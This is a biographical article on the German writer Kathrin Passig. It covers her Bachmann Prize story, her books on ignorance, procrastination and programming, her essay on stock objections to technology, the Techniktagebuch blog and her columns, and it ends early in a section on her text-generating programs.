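# Kathrin Passig: her career as a writer and how she came to comment on AI

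## The Zentrale Intelligenz Agentur, the Riesenmaschine blog and the Bachmann Prize (to 2006)

Kathrin Passig (born 1970) is a German writer of non-fiction, essays and newspaper columns who lives in Berlin. In 2006 she won the Ingeborg Bachmann Prize, one of the best-known awards for literature in German, with her first attempt at fiction. Much of what she has published since then is about how people use technology, how they object to it and, more recently, what to make of artificial intelligence (AI). She has co-founded two group blogs that won the Grimme Online Award, a German prize for online journalism and web projects, and built programs that generate text. She won the Johann Heinrich Merck Prize in 2016 and the Heinrich Mann Prize in 2021 for her essays.

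Passig was working on the web before she wrote her prize-winning short story. In *Einerseits und andererseits im Internet*, Langhoff (2012) reviewed a book about the internet that Passig had written with the blogger Sascha Lobo. She introduced them both as pioneers of "Web 2.0", the name then current for websites whose users supply the content, and listed Passig's credentials as a blog and many publications on the internet.

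Passig comes from Deggendorf, a small town in Lower Bavaria, and studied English and German in Regensburg and Berlin. With Ira Strübel she wrote *Die Wahl der Qual* (2000), whose title reverses the German phrase for having too much to choose from. They also wrote columns together, which came out as a book in 2007. Passig has also translated the crime novelists Harlan Coben and William Leonard Marshall, the journalist Jacob Weisberg and Bob Dylan from English. She describes her occupation as "Sachbuchautorin und Sachenausdenkerin", roughly "non-fiction author and thinker-up of things".

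### A company without an office

Passig co-founded the Berlin agency Zentrale Intelligenz Agentur (ZIA), whose name is a literal German translation of "Central Intelligence Agency". The ZIA was a loose network of writers and designers, part think tank and part design studio, that worked on cultural trends and digital media. According to Traduki's short biography, *Kathrin Passig*, she was its director for many years. She remained involved until 2009, and colleagues from the agency co-wrote several of her later books.

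The ZIA had no office, so its members needed software to work together. Passig developed some of the collaboration tools they used, which made programming part of her job there. The experience was still useful in 2014, when she ran the workshops on tools at a conference called Digital Bauhaus. By then she was introducing herself as a writer, journalist and "bad programmer".

### Riesenmaschine

Riesenmaschine ("giant machine"), a group blog about new products and inventions, grew out of the ZIA. Its subtitle was "das brandneue Universum" ("the brand-new universe"). Passig both edited and programmed the blog, a combination that was unusual for a literary author in 2006 and that recurs throughout her career.

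Riesenmaschine was a late addition to the shortlist for the 2006 Grimme Online Award. The nominating commission had initially picked 22 other websites. In a statement issued with that list, it complained that good experiments made specifically for the web were still rare, which it found all the stranger because the tools for making them had never been so widespread (Grimme-Institut, 2006). On 12 May the jury used its right to add two more sites from the pool of entries, including Riesenmaschine.

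The other was the news section of heise online, which reports daily on the internet and digital media. The jury put heise in the category "information" and Riesenmaschine in "culture and entertainment". According to the Grimme-Institut's *Grimme Online Award 2006* (2006), the jurors praised the blog for taking up phenomena and events of the day with wit and intelligent criticism, in well-chosen texts and pictures, and for sometimes carrying them to absurdity in an enjoyable way. They valued its tone and its way of looking at new things, which was neither that of the trade press nor that of a critic warning against them. They did not mention the reliability of its product news. Riesenmaschine went on to win, and the ceremony was on 2 June.

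The literary and internet worlds already overlapped. Peter Glaser, one of the Grimme jurors, was a writer and a specialist in online matters. In remarks that the Grimme-Institut (2006) published when it presented the jury, he named blogs, and the discussions they set off and amplified, as the thing to watch. *The Ingeborg Bachmann Prize*, a page by the Austrian broadcaster ORF, lists Glaser as the 2002 winner. Passig won the same prize a few weeks after the Grimme ceremony.

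### How the Klagenfurt competition works

The prize commemorates the Austrian writer Ingeborg Bachmann (1926–1973), and its winner is chosen through three days of public readings in Klagenfurt. According to *31. Festival of German-Language Literature / Ingeborg Bachmann Prize, 2007*, each invited author reads for about 25 minutes from an unpublished text they wrote in German. A moderator then leads the jury's discussion of the text in front of the audience. The prize money was 25,000 euros for the first time in 2006.

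ORF's *Die Autorinnen und Autoren 2006* names eighteen contestants that year, fourteen of them from Germany and two each from Austria and Switzerland. Nine jurors faced them, according to ORF's *Die Jury*, among them Iris Radisch, Ursula März, Burkhard Spinnen and Daniela Strigl. (Two years later the organisers cut the field to fourteen authors and the jury to seven.)

Contestants had some reason to be nervous, since the competition owed its fame partly to the harshness of its early juries. In an address published by ORF (2016), a speaker at that year's event recalled the writer Michael Köhlmeier's account of the 1980s, when the debates sometimes became a "Literaturvernichtungsorgie", an orgy of literary annihilation. The speaker said that criticism could then seem to have replaced literature altogether in weight, power and appeal, and regretted that this picture of Klagenfurt had lasted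 so long.

### "Sie befinden sich hier"

Passig's entry was a short story, "Sie befinden sich hier", which Lucy Powell translated into English as "You Are Here". The title is the phrase printed beside the dot on a public map. The first-person narrator is freezing to death in a winter storm and fighting to survive.

Judging by the newspapers, Passig's story stood apart from the other entries. Joris, in *Ingeborg Bachmann Prize awarded to Kathrin Passig*, reproduced a digest of the coverage from signandsight, a website that summarised the German arts pages in English. Paul Jandl of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* had noticed that authors were writing about social settings instead of themselves. Claudia Klischat wrote about people on welfare, Clemens Meyer about a prison inmate, and Andreas Merkel about a key account manager. Jandl thought the craft so perfect that it was nearly boring, and said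 the texts were "made for critique".

Like Jandl, Elmar Krekeler complained in *Die Welt* of a competence that took no risks. He wrote that the authors kept the world at a distance, as if afraid of burning themselves, and he wanted somebody to knock him off his feet. He made one exception, for Passig, the winner. He called her story "a dead funny thriller", and also a parable and a picture of the world we find ourselves in, full of stray and desperate jokes.

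Passig won both the main prize and the audience award, according to Werkleitz's *Kathrin Passig*, so professional critics and ordinary listeners chose the same text. Lena Schätte also won both in 2026, when the public could vote online and the audience award carried 7,000 euros, according to stol.it's *Jubiläums-Bachmann-Preis für Lena Schätte*.

### Was the story calculated to win?

Sitting in the audience at Klagenfurt the year before had persuaded Passig to compete. In an interview with the website of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which Joris also includes, she said she had learned from watching that her text should on no account be funny, and that it should not be about relationship problems or contain bad dialogue.

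Remarks like this make people wonder whether an author has simply worked out what a jury likes. Klingenböck (2010), in *Zur „Wir“-Konstruktion am Beispiel von Linda Stift*, observes that the question of calculation, and whether it is legitimate, often comes up at literary competitions like this one. Klingenböck's example is from 2009, when the Austrian author Linda Stift read a story about migrants in the back of a lorry. The subject was topical enough to count on some goodwill, and critics called the story honourable and brave. The jury still rejected it almost unanimously, mainly because Stift had told it in the first person plural.

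A promising subject is therefore not enough to win over the jury, and Passig had not even claimed to have found one. She prepared openly, but her three rules are all prohibitions. Following them would have kept her from repeating what had tired her as a listener, but would not have given her the idea of writing about someone freezing to death or shown her how to do it well.

She did not keep the first of them either. The audience laughed during the reading. Passig said she was surprised and tried to look stern ("I'm talking about people dying!"), and wondered afterwards whether the video introducing her had put everyone in the wrong mood. Krekeler's praise for the jokes suggests that the laughter was due more to the text than to the video.

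## The co-written books and the essay on stock objections to new technology (2007 to 2013)

After winning the Bachmann Prize, Passig published non-fiction rather than a novel. She wrote most of her books from 2007 to 2013 with co-authors, and much of this work is about people who are stuck: scientists without an explanation, walkers who are lost, procrastinators, and beginners whose programs do not run. In 2009 she also wrote an essay about the complaints people make whenever a new technology appears, and in 2013 she made it the title piece of a book.

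### Ignorance and getting lost: the books with Aleks Scholz

In 2007, Passig and the astrophysicist Aleks Scholz published *Lexikon des Unwissens* ("Encyclopedia of Ignorance"), a collection of 42 questions that science had not answered. They announced it as the first book to leave its readers knowing less than before, "but at a high level".

They counted a question as ignorance only if specialists had not largely agreed on an answer, researchers had studied it closely enough to outline what was unknown, and somebody could in principle solve it. The last rule excluded many historical puzzles, such as why the *Mary Celeste* was drifting in the Atlantic without a crew in 1872. Importance mattered less. The book covers the purring of cats as well as dark matter, and includes only about 15 of the 125 big questions that the journal *Science* had listed in 2005.

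Passig and Scholz compare human knowledge to a map where the unknown lies under the seas and lakes. Each entry is a walk around one lake. The reader sees the water from all sides and may go a little way out on a jetty, but never finds out what is in the middle.

The first entry, for example, is about eels. Aristotle thought that eels hatched from river mud. Carlo Mondini found their ovaries in 1777, and almost a century later Simon von Syrski found the testes, which puzzlingly contained no sperm. Sigmund Freud, then a zoology student, dissected about 400 eels in search of the male organs but discovered nothing new. In the late 19th century, two biologists showed that a flat, transparent sea creature, previously classed as a separate species, was the eel's larva. The Dane Johannes Schmidt then traced the larvae back across the Atlantic. They were smaller the closer he came to America, and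 he found the smallest in the Sargasso Sea, south of Bermuda.

By the time Passig and Scholz were writing, zoologists knew most of the eel's life story. The larvae take several years to reach Europe, where they grow up in rivers. As adults they return to the sea, living on their body fat because their digestive tract withers. But nobody had seen eels spawn in the wild or found the parents' skeletons.

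In 1959 the zoologist Denys Tucker proposed that European eels never complete the journey back and that the young ones arriving in Europe descend from American eels. Genetic differences between the two populations ruled this out. Dutch researchers made eels swim in a tank for half a year without food. The eels covered 5,500 kilometres and lost a fifth of their weight, so they seem able to swim that far. The Japanese researcher Tsukamoto and his colleagues later reported eels that had spent their whole lives in the Atlantic, which put the migration theory in doubt. The entry departs slightly from the book's first rule, since zoologists had long accepted the Sargasso Sea as the birthplace and only the last step was missing.

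Passig and Scholz also explained why the public hears so little about gaps like this. Journalists prefer finished results, and "Mystery of X finally solved" is a more popular headline than "Nothing new about X". They counted about three reports in the previous ten years that ball lightning had been conclusively explained, and they took such reports as a sure sign that nobody knew the answer.

They expected their book to get shorter as researchers answered its questions, and hoped that their great-grandchildren would feel clever reading it. Some of the questions were already old. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which would have fitted just as well into an encyclopedia of ignorance from 1907.

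In the introduction, Passig and her co-author invited readers to suggest topics for a later edition. A sequel, *Das neue Lexikon des Unwissens*, followed in 2011, with Kai Schreiber as third author.

*Verirren* (Passig and Scholz, 2010) is about getting lost. Its subtitle, "a guide for beginners and advanced learners", presents getting lost as a skill that people can practise. Library cataloguers classified the book under the social study of space and place, and added the code for humorous treatment.

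### Procrastination and the internet: the books with Sascha Lobo

Passig and Lobo first wrote a book for people who put things off, *Dinge geregelt kriegen – ohne einen Funken Selbstdisziplin* ("Getting things done without a spark of self-discipline"). The online magazine Eurozine dates it to 2008. Passig has joked that it sells well to people who definitely mean to read it soon. The publisher Rowohlt issued a new paperback in 2022.

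Passig and Lobo advise procrastinators to analyse their situation, use a handful of tricks and, above all, look at the problem differently, instead of giving them the usual advice to pull themselves together. In *dinge geregelt kriegen*, a note on his website, Lobo admits that the book's title promises too much. He writes that everything in the book is true, but that an honest title, which did not fit on the cover, would have said that readers will still get hardly anything done and will suffer less from it.

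This makes the case against self-discipline more modest and more believable. Some of the misery of procrastination comes from self-reproach, and a demand for more willpower adds to that even when the work stays undone. Lobo is not a neutral judge of his own book, but here he plays down its value. He also says he still relies on many of its ideas to cope with his own lack of organisation.

Passig and Lobo published their second book together, *Internet – Segen oder Fluch* ("The internet: blessing or curse"), in October 2012. It covered the public disputes between internet optimists and critics over whether smartphones made people freer or more dependent, whether the internet helped creative people or destroyed intellectual property, and whether it would spread democracy or allow dictatorships to watch everyone.

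Passig and Lobo did not take sides. Langhoff called the book ambitious and summed up its message with a line from a German pop song: everything could be so simple, but it isn't. In several of these disputes both sides can be right, because the same network can help protesters organise and help the police find them. Readers who want a verdict may still find the message thin. The Federal Agency for Civic Education, a German public body, published its own edition of the book the same year.

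### A programming book for bad programmers

Passig and Jander (2013) wrote *Weniger schlecht programmieren* ("Programming less badly") for beginners and hobby programmers. O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books, released it in December 2013. Johannes Jander is an experienced software developer. Passig was by then introducing herself at conferences as a bad programmer, although she had built working tools for the ZIA.

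The label is a joke, but it suits the book's argument. According to Passig and Jander, bad programmers tend to treat their mistakes as personal failings, saying that they are no good at abstract thinking or that they are untidy people who ought to try harder. They learn nothing from a mistake when they explain it this way. Passig and Lobo had already rejected the same diagnosis for procrastinators. A writer who cheerfully admits to programming badly can skip the self-reproach and look at how the error happened.

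Early in the book, Passig and Jander set out the idea that programs are a form of communication, and much of their advice follows from it. One example is the naming of variables, the labelled places where a program keeps its data. They describe programmers who are in a hurry and choose "tmp", "var1" or, if need be, "dings" ("thingy"), and others who sense that the name will affect the whole project and cannot decide. If other people will read the code, it is worth spending some time on a name that makes clear what the variable holds.

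Passig and Jander return to getting lost, the subject of *Verirren*, in their advice on finding errors. Lost hikers often make things worse by acting without thinking, so hiking clubs and national parks publish advice on how to reach safety or at least avoid deeper trouble. A programmer with a bug can make the same mistake. Passig and Jander also recommend watching for small warning signs, as the rock band Van Halen did. The band's contracts required a bowl of M&Ms backstage with no brown ones. If the band found a brown one, the organiser had probably not read the contract properly, and the stage equipment needed checking too.

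The last chapter is for readers who have finished the book and still feel like bad programmers. They may think they need another 180 years to become mediocre, and be annoyed with themselves and the authors. Passig and Jander assure them that this is not a bad sign.

### Nine stock objections

Passig published "Standardsituationen der Technologiekritik" in the December 2009 issue of the German journal *Merkur*. In football, a *Standardsituation* is a set piece, such as a corner or a free kick, which players can rehearse. Eurozine published Saul Lipetz's English translation of the essay in September 2010.

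Passig, in *Commonplaces of technology critique*, begins with colour words. In 1969 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay reported that languages acquire these in a fixed order. A language with only two has words for light and dark, the third is always red, and green or yellow comes next. Passig thinks that people's reactions to a new technology follow a similar path, and she numbers the steps:

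1. **"What the hell is it good for?"** An IBM engineer, Robert Lloyd, asked this about the microprocessor in 1968.
2. **"Who wants it anyway?"** The film studio boss Harry M. Warner supposedly asked in 1927 who wanted to hear actors talk.
3. **"The only people who want this innovation are dubious or privileged minorities."** In 1997 Hanno Kühnert wrote in *Merkur* itself that women avoided the web, which therefore lacked an important group of buyers.
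4. **It is a fad and may go away.** Thomas Edison said in 1922 that the radio craze would die out.
5. **It will change nothing.** The chief of the French general staff told parliament this about the machine gun in 1920. Passig lists three variants. The invention is only a toy (Lord Kitchener on the first tanks), it will not make money (the flight pioneer Octave Chanute on aeroplanes in 1904), or its users have nothing to say to each other. Henry David Thoreau suspected the last of Maine and Texas when a telegraph line was to connect them.
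6. **It is quite good, but not good enough.** It costs too much, or it is slow, complicated or unreliable. In 1591 Colonel Sir John Smyth advised the English privy council against replacing bows with muskets, because firearms went wrong in so many ways.
7. **"Those weaker than I am can't handle it!"** A German encyclopedia of education warned in 1844 that too much reading made people idle and slackened the powers of the soul.
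8. **It is bad manners.** In the early days of printing, a printed book was a rude gift, and until the 1980s so was a typed private letter.
9. **It makes people think, write or read worse.** In 1897 American newspaper publishers discussed whether typewriters were lowering the standard of reporters' work.

Critics occasionally notice that others have raised the same objections before. They then argue that this time is different and much worse, as the American essayist Sven Birkerts did in 1994. He wrote that earlier generations had had time to get used to new technology, which he likened to a transplanted organ, whereas people now were rushing headlong forwards.

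Passig estimates that an innovation takes ten to fifteen years to get past the predictable criticism. The criticism starts over with each new innovation, which she says is why people complained so much about the internet in the late 2000s. Critics had almost finished with the World Wide Web when Twitter arrived, and they went back to asking what the new technology was for.

### Why people repeat them

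People object to new technology partly because it gets in the way of their habits. Passig quotes a student who walked from Tübingen to Ulm in 1790 and reported that locals kept destroying the new signposts because they knew the way home, even drunk, and saw no need for them. She also suspects that complaints about manners come from people who do not want to face an innovation they haven't agreed to.

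Her main explanation is that what people say about a new technology depends heavily on their age and very little on the technology. At 25 or 30, a new technology raises their status and lets them know more than others. Some years later they have to defend that advantage against the next invention, and people who laughed off the objections to the internet in the 1990s start using the same objections against whatever has come after it.

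Experience makes it worse, because adults have "too many solutions to problems that no longer exist". Passig's example is a 1996 interview with the journalist Friedrich Küppersbusch, then 35, who compared chatting on the internet to the CB radio of the 1970s. At the end he admitted that his weariness came from a school newspaper he had set up at 15. It was open to 1,500 pupils, and they had made nothing of the chance.

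Passig advises her readers and herself to avoid the stock objections, especially when giving an unrequested opinion in public. She also recommends forgetting things on purpose, which is harder. She compares people who keep the world view of their youth to men with a comb-over, who see much the same thing in the mirror as they used to, while everybody else sees three hairs across a bald head. She hopes the government will one day offer courses in which adults can unlearn what they know about libraries, typewriters, publishing houses or television.

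### Can an old objection be right?

Passig writes that the old objections on her list are "not automatically unjustified", but that valid criticism is unlikely to be among them. If every new technology had brought a real decline, the world would be like an M. C. Escher drawing in which a staircase always leads down yet returns to where it began.

The staircase shows that the critics cannot all have been right, but Passig's examples are a poor guide to how often they were wrong, because nearly all of them concern inventions that succeeded. People remember the banker who called the car a fad but rarely collect correct predictions about gadgets that vanished. CB radio, which Küppersbusch brought up, was a craze that faded, so anyone who had raised objection four against it would have been right.

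Some of the critics she quotes were also right about the technology of their time and wrong only about its future. Peter Glaser, later one of the jurors who put Riesenmaschine on the Grimme shortlist, reported in 1996 that the web was slow and that experts expected it to get slower. Kühnert complained the same year that a search engine had given him 1,881 results for the word "internet" and that he had lost patience after about 120. Google's founders fixed that problem two years later. Passig criticizes people like Kühnert for treating such defects as laws of nature and assuming that they will grow, which is a fair criticism of their forecasts.

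Her explanation by age has a similar limit, because knowing why a 50-year-old dislikes a technology does not settle whether the dislike is justified. The argument also casts doubt on young people's enthusiasm, since Passig says 25-year-olds like new technology partly because it gives them an advantage over others. When she mentions a psychologist who studied 16,000 students and partly blamed social media for their narcissism, she treats this as an example of objection seven without examining the data. The study may well have been bad, but its resemblance to a warning from 1844 is not evidence of that.

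The fixed order is the weakest part of the comparison with colour words, since her own Twitter examples include objections one, three and a variant of five, all from 2008. She does show, with examples from more than four centuries, that the same few complaints recur whatever the invention. That is enough to support her advice, because it gives anyone whose worry is on the list reason to look for evidence about the particular technology before repeating it.

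In *Standardsituationen der Technologiekritik*, a short book published by Suhrkamp, Passig (2013) collected the essay with five others she had written for *Merkur*. She moves from the general pattern to particular cases, including e-books, internet forums and the "Quantified Self" movement, whose members record data about their own bodies and habits. According to the publisher, Passig looks more closely at these cases because stock reactions do not necessarily help anyone understand them.

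Her approach leaves her open to the complaint that she is too easy on technology, but she seems to have been comfortable with that. She subtitled *Strom und Vorurteil*, a later collection of newspaper columns, "52 largely uncritical columns" and called the opening piece "The unpolitical is political (at least a bit)" (Passig, 2020).

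## The Techniktagebuch blog and the newspaper columns (2014 to 2026)

In February 2014, two months after the programming book came out, Passig started Techniktagebuch ("technology diary"), a group blog about technology in everyday life. Its motto is "Ja, jetzt ist das langweilig. Aber in zwanzig Jahren!" ("Yes, it's boring now. But in twenty years!"). She and her co-authors write down how they use technology, new or old, whereas her earlier essay on stock objections was about what people say when a technology is new.

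### How the blog works

About 500 people contributed in the first five years. Some thirty of them, as Passig wrote in 2019, were in a permanent editorial chat.

The blog's contributors describe the present and the past as they remember it, which led to a running joke about the blog's age. *best of techniktagebuch2024* (Aydın, Bergmann and colleagues, 2024) reprints the prefaces to the blog's e-book editions. In the first, from February 2015, André Spiegel celebrated the blog's 59th anniversary, because its entries went back to 1956. As part of the same joke, the blog turned 84 two years later.

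The editors publish an e-book edition every year around the blog's birthday in February, with titles that sound like the entries. The 2020 edition was called "Wi-Fi symbols on the outside, disappointment on the inside", and the 2022 edition was named after an instruction to press SET and FUNC together, then hold MODE for three seconds. In one preface, Passig promised that authors who rejected the German spelling reform could keep spelling as they liked. The 2023 preface is signed by the chatbot ChatGPT and describes the book as a hand-picked selection of the best entries, though according to a footnote "all" would be more accurate. There is also a printout of the blog on two kilometres of continuous paper.

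Techniktagebuch won the Grimme Online Award in 2019, Passig's second after Riesenmaschine. The jury, which Passig quotes in her collection of author biographies, credited her and Anne Schüßler with creating a unique place on the web. It described the blog as a timeline that records progress and the unpredictable side of how people and machines get along, and also praised its longevity.

### What the authors write down

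In a typical entry on Passig and her colleagues' blog from late 2020, Volker König describes renaming his two robot vacuum cleaners. Google's voice assistant listed them as "DEEBOT Slim 2" and "DEEBOT OZMO 920", which he found too silly to say aloud. He called the older one Marvin, after the miserable android in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, because it kept getting stuck under the sofa and beeping for help. That name worked, but when he called the new one Annalee, after an android in the *Alien* films, the assistant turned this into "Anne Lee" and searched the web for that name. He then tried "Wischi", from the German word for mopping, but it came out as "Vichy", and the robot is now called Wischwasch.

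Other entries are about a past that hardly anyone has recorded. Passig interviewed Heidi Hecht about the programs she had written as a biology student in Freiburg in the early 1970s. The first, DROS1, worked out the genes of fruit flies from the visible features of the flies the user crossed. Hecht typed it on a teleprinter connected to the university's computer, one of seven or eight teleprinters in the room.

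Passig also wrote about some cheques her bank had once given her. She still had the plastic wallet and a warning to look after the cheques on holiday, but by 2020 she no longer knew why she had asked for them. She thought she had probably been planning a trip abroad, and that people took the cheques to a bank there to get local money. She was unsure of the details, although cashing cheques had been normal at the time.

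Such gaps are the best argument for the motto. In his 2022 preface, Markus Winninghoff observed that entries written from memory are mostly about moments that mattered to the writer. Entries about the present often seem insignificant, and he thought this made them valuable. People remember their first computer, but in 2040 nobody will remember what name they had to call a vacuum cleaner to start it.

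Passig went further in the preface for the tenth anniversary, which Aydın and colleagues include. She wrote that memories have a far shorter lifespan than people. The things she had described ten years earlier were now strange to her. Older memories, which she had kept for twenty or twenty-five years before writing them down, now existed only as texts that she read with astonishment. She considered Jean-Jacques Rousseau's belief that he forgot whatever he put on paper, but preferred the simpler explanation that the memories would have gone anyway. She also decided that "in ten years" or even "in five years" would have been true enough for the motto, although "twenty" had a better rhythm.

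### No normal way to use technology

In one of her first newspaper columns, Passig wrote that Techniktagebuch had cured her of laughing at other people's habits, such as buying a remote control for the lights and sticking it to the wall next to the light switch. The blog's entries, and even more the conversations in its editorial chat, had persuaded her that there is no normal, sensible use of technology.

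This was true even of members who worked with fairly new technology for a living. One used his laptop as an electric blanket and wrote a script that made the processor work harder when he wanted more heat, so he didn't have to walk to the thermostat. Two trained computer scientists couldn't transfer a photo from one smartphone to another, so they photographed the first phone's screen with the second. Others buried backup disks in friends' gardens. Passig compared the experience to reading the Kinsey Reports, the American studies of sexual behaviour from around 1950, from which readers learned that supposedly rare deviations were hard to distinguish from the normal case.

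The chat cannot show how common such habits are. Critics objected that Kinsey had relied too much on volunteers, and the people in the chat are also volunteers, who have joined a blog about technology and like a good story. One of them, writing as Virtualista, admitted in the 2019 preface that authors sometimes have to stop themselves from taking extra detours to find material.

Passig's practical conclusion, which does not depend on the numbers, is that people who do something differently probably have reasons that a visitor does not understand. She had often told people that there must be an easier way and offered to set it up quickly. The easier way would turn out to need a new operating system or a new device, and hours or days later everybody agreed that the old solution had not been so bad.

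She used the same idea against the popular advice to use technology in a "balanced" way. A tightrope walker can fall off on either side and knows where the middle is, but nobody has agreed on the two extremes of technology use. People rode the first lifts only upwards and took the stairs down. At the Karstadt department store in Berlin, built in the late 1920s, the escalators ran only upwards during the day. Nobody recommends this kind of balance any more. Passig thought it would be more honest for advisers to recommend what they and their friends do, "or a bit less".

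### A column a week, a book a year

In January 2019 Passig began a weekly column in the weekend magazine of the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, a daily newspaper. The first column was about attention spans. At a meeting of European cultural magazines, editors had discussed how to get people to read fewer tweets and more long essays. Passig replied that anyone who follows the tweets on a subject for several years has a rather long attention span. She borrowed the idea from the American economist Tyler Cowen. She had read one of his books a few years earlier, and said she would hardly remember what it was about if she had not kept reading his short daily posts.

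She then applied this to the column itself. If she and her readers kept going, they would have got through a short book by the end of the year, and if she gave up halfway, she would have been a successful columnist for a while rather than someone who had failed at a book.

The newspaper lets Passig do what she likes with each column from the week after it appears, which she calls unusual, so she published the 52 columns of 2019 herself as *Strom und Vorurteil*. The title replaces the pride in *Pride and Prejudice* with electricity. Three more volumes of 52 columns each followed: *Je Türenknall, desto wiederkomm* in January 2021, *Katze der Zukunft* in June 2022 and *Die Locomotive verstehen*, with the columns of 2022, in March 2023. The last of these is the latest in Passig's own list and brings the total to 208 columns.

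On her website, Passig lists both paid and free copies of *Strom und Vorurteil*. The paperback and e-book from Amazon and the e-book from Google Play are marked "I get money", and the free copies, on her own site and at Library Genesis, are marked "I don't get money". Library Genesis is a shadow library, a website that distributes books mostly without their publishers' permission. Few authors could send readers there, because their publishers hold the rights. Passig has no publisher for these books, and she had already earned money from the columns when they first appeared.

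Amazon prints each paperback only when somebody orders it, so she does not have to deal with shipping or invoices. She could also put whatever she wanted on the back cover. On Twitter she asked for comments on the book, but only from people who did not know what was in it. The designer, Gregor Weichbrodt, commented that she had paid him very badly for the cover. When she found a hyphenation error on the first page, she advertised the faulty copies as a collector's edition. She described the whole process, including a defective cover template from Amazon, in Techniktagebuch.

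The blog's editors also helped with the columns. Passig thanks them for many of her comparisons, titles, subjects and examples, and they sometimes corrected her. For a column comparing losing oneself in a book with wasting an evening online, she suspected that the only difference was between paper and a screen. She asked the editors ("sample: 4 people"), and they all disagreed, saying that people regret the time afterwards in one case and not the other. She printed their answer and added that an observer still could not tell the two apart.

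### Why she writes in favour of the net

In the preface to *Strom und Vorurteil*, Passig explains that the columns leave out what is wrong with the internet because very many people already criticize it. Sometimes it seems to her that nearly everybody else does. She allows that this may be an illusion, since organizers of critical events often invite her to play the "Gutfindebunny", the bunny who likes things.

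Her more important point is that people have to like the net before they will defend it. Hardly anyone will protect a new thing from bad decisions unless somebody occasionally explains what is enjoyable or useful about it. She adds that she got to know the internet in the 1990s as an improvement to the world and does not want to be talked out of that view so soon. She admits this could be called stubbornness.

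Her point about liking is persuasive for things people can easily do without, such as a small forum or an odd online game. It is less persuasive for the internet as a whole, which many people would defend because they need it. Leaving the criticism to others also works only for readers who read those critics, as she tells them to.

Although the subtitle promises uncritical columns, Passig does criticize, mostly the critics of technology. In the title column she takes on the complaint that digital technology uses too much electricity. Journalists like to compare its consumption with that of a whole country, which sounds enormous but does not show how it compares with other activities. Passig prefers to compare digital technology with a newspaper. The Berlin daily *taz* had calculated in 2010 that each copy it sold caused about 300 grams of greenhouse gases, measured as carbon dioxide. A Google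 search causes 0.2 grams according to Google and seven according to its critics, so one newspaper causes as much as either 1,500 searches or 42. Passig asks readers not to invite her to panel discussions to argue that searches can replace newspapers. She argues that critics find the energy argument most convenient when strangers use the energy for something the critics already consider pointless.

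This is a good objection to selective outrage, but it does not settle whether total consumption is too high, because a small amount per search can still add up. Passig concedes that consumption is rising more steeply than people are used to and that it is right to work on reducing it.

In another column she discusses research on the "filter bubble", the theory that personalized search results and social networks show people only what they already believe. The first of three studies she describes found that most active Twitter users post news that is politically more moderate than the news they receive. In the second, an experiment, groups of like-minded people answered factual questions more accurately after exchanging views among themselves. The third found no significant link between where people got their political news and how radical their views on the EU were. Passig points out that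 the experiment did not take place on a real social network. All three studies support her side, so readers do not learn whether others contradict them. But unlike in her 2009 essay, she argues here from evidence about a particular technology.

### "I don't need that"

Passig has raised the stock objections to new technology herself. In "Brauch ich nicht" ("I don't need that"), she recalls that she at first had no need for a mobile phone. Later she thought a camera in a phone was the most unnecessary thing in the world, and she had just got used to it when phones came out with second and third cameras. In 2017 she made fun of the electric mopeds for hire in Berlin. Smart-home devices still seem so useless to her that she has not got round to finding reasons for her lack of interest.

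She rejects the objection because other people live differently. Critics call electric kick scooters pointless because they replace walking rather than car journeys. But a representative of the hire company Grin Scooters said at a trade fair that more women than men used them in Latin America, because they felt safer than on foot. People also mock lifts, grocery deliveries and ready-cut fruit as services for the rich or lazy, although these help people who have difficulty getting around. Passig puts this group at about a quarter of the population, if it includes everybody with a pram, small children or heavy luggage.

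The scooter example comes from a company that rents out scooters. Even if it is accurate, it does not answer the complaint about the climate, but it does show that scooters are not pointless. Passig never finds out what smart-home devices are for, and says this does not matter. She would not even call the fidget spinner useless, in case somebody builds a fusion reactor out of a few billion of them. She recommends learning to stay relaxed about products one has no use for.

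### What gets lost when a tool becomes easy

"Knopf und Kritik" ("Button and criticism") is about a more serious complaint. In the 19th century, photographers had to prepare their own film material. Later they could buy it, and eventually they only had to press a button. At this point, Passig writes, critics complain that knowledge is disappearing and that everybody uses the same standardized material. They did so again in the 1980s, when cheap printers let anyone design a page in ten ugly typefaces, and later when AOL offered easy access to a simplified internet.

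Passig agrees with them that skills and freedoms are vanishing everywhere, and that a glued paperback is no substitute for an illuminated manuscript. But she argues that easier tools also bring in more people, who use them in ways the specialists had not thought of. Without cheap cameras there would be no broad photographic record of everyday life, which historians and sociologists now value. Standards can rise too, and she believes that people on average take better photographs than ever, though she excludes herself.

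Critics notice the losses first, especially when the lost skills are their own, and recognize the gains only later. This is a sensible warning against judging too early, but it could excuse almost any loss, because someone can always promise gains that nobody can see yet. Passig also treats criticism of AOL and Facebook as a case of the same complaint, but part of that criticism concerns who controls the place where people publish, which having more users does not resolve.

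### Prizes, time travel and an unfinished book

Passig received two prizes for her essays in these years. The German Academy for Language and Literature awarded her the Johann Heinrich Merck Prize for literary criticism and essays in autumn 2016, and the Academy of Arts in Berlin awarded her the Heinrich Mann Prize for essay writing in January 2021. The Austrian publisher Droschl also published her book *Vielleicht ist das neu und erfreulich* ("Perhaps this is new and welcome"), on technology, literature and criticism, which Poesiefestival (2020) dates to 2019.

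Passig published another book with Aleks Scholz, *Handbuch für Zeitreisende* ("Handbook for time travellers"), in May 2020. According to its subtitle, it covers trips from the dinosaurs to the fall of the Berlin Wall. While they were working on it, Passig described it as a book about the logistics of time travel.

Some biographies of Passig wrongly include *Neue Staaten erfinden* ("Inventing new states"), a book about how politics develops on the internet. The organizers of a Eurozine conference in autumn 2018 listed it as a publication of that year, but Passig's own text for the conference did not mention it. In the summer of 2019 she wrote that Rowohlt would publish it "before the internet dies out again", and that autumn she still called it a work in progress. It is not among the new books she listed between January 2020 and March 2023.

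## From text-generating programs to commenting on AI (2009 to 2026)

By the time Passig started her newspaper column in 2019, she had been running text-generating programs for about ten years. Most of them are jokes, but people who saw them wanted to know whether a program could be an author and what was left for its maker to do. So she had to think about these questions before language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, raised them for every writer.

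### Artificial stupidity

Zufallsshirt ("random shirt") is an online shop whose program designs unique T-shirts at random. Passig introduced it in 2014 as "an experiment in artificial stupidity". She later used the program to design the cover of the first Techniktagebuch e-book, and by 2020 she was getting most of her lecture titles from it. It also supplied the material for her project "Poetry Blackout", which, according to Poesiefestival, came out in 2019 in a journal of digital zines. In her short biographies, she lists the program as a source of income, along with books, essays and lectures.

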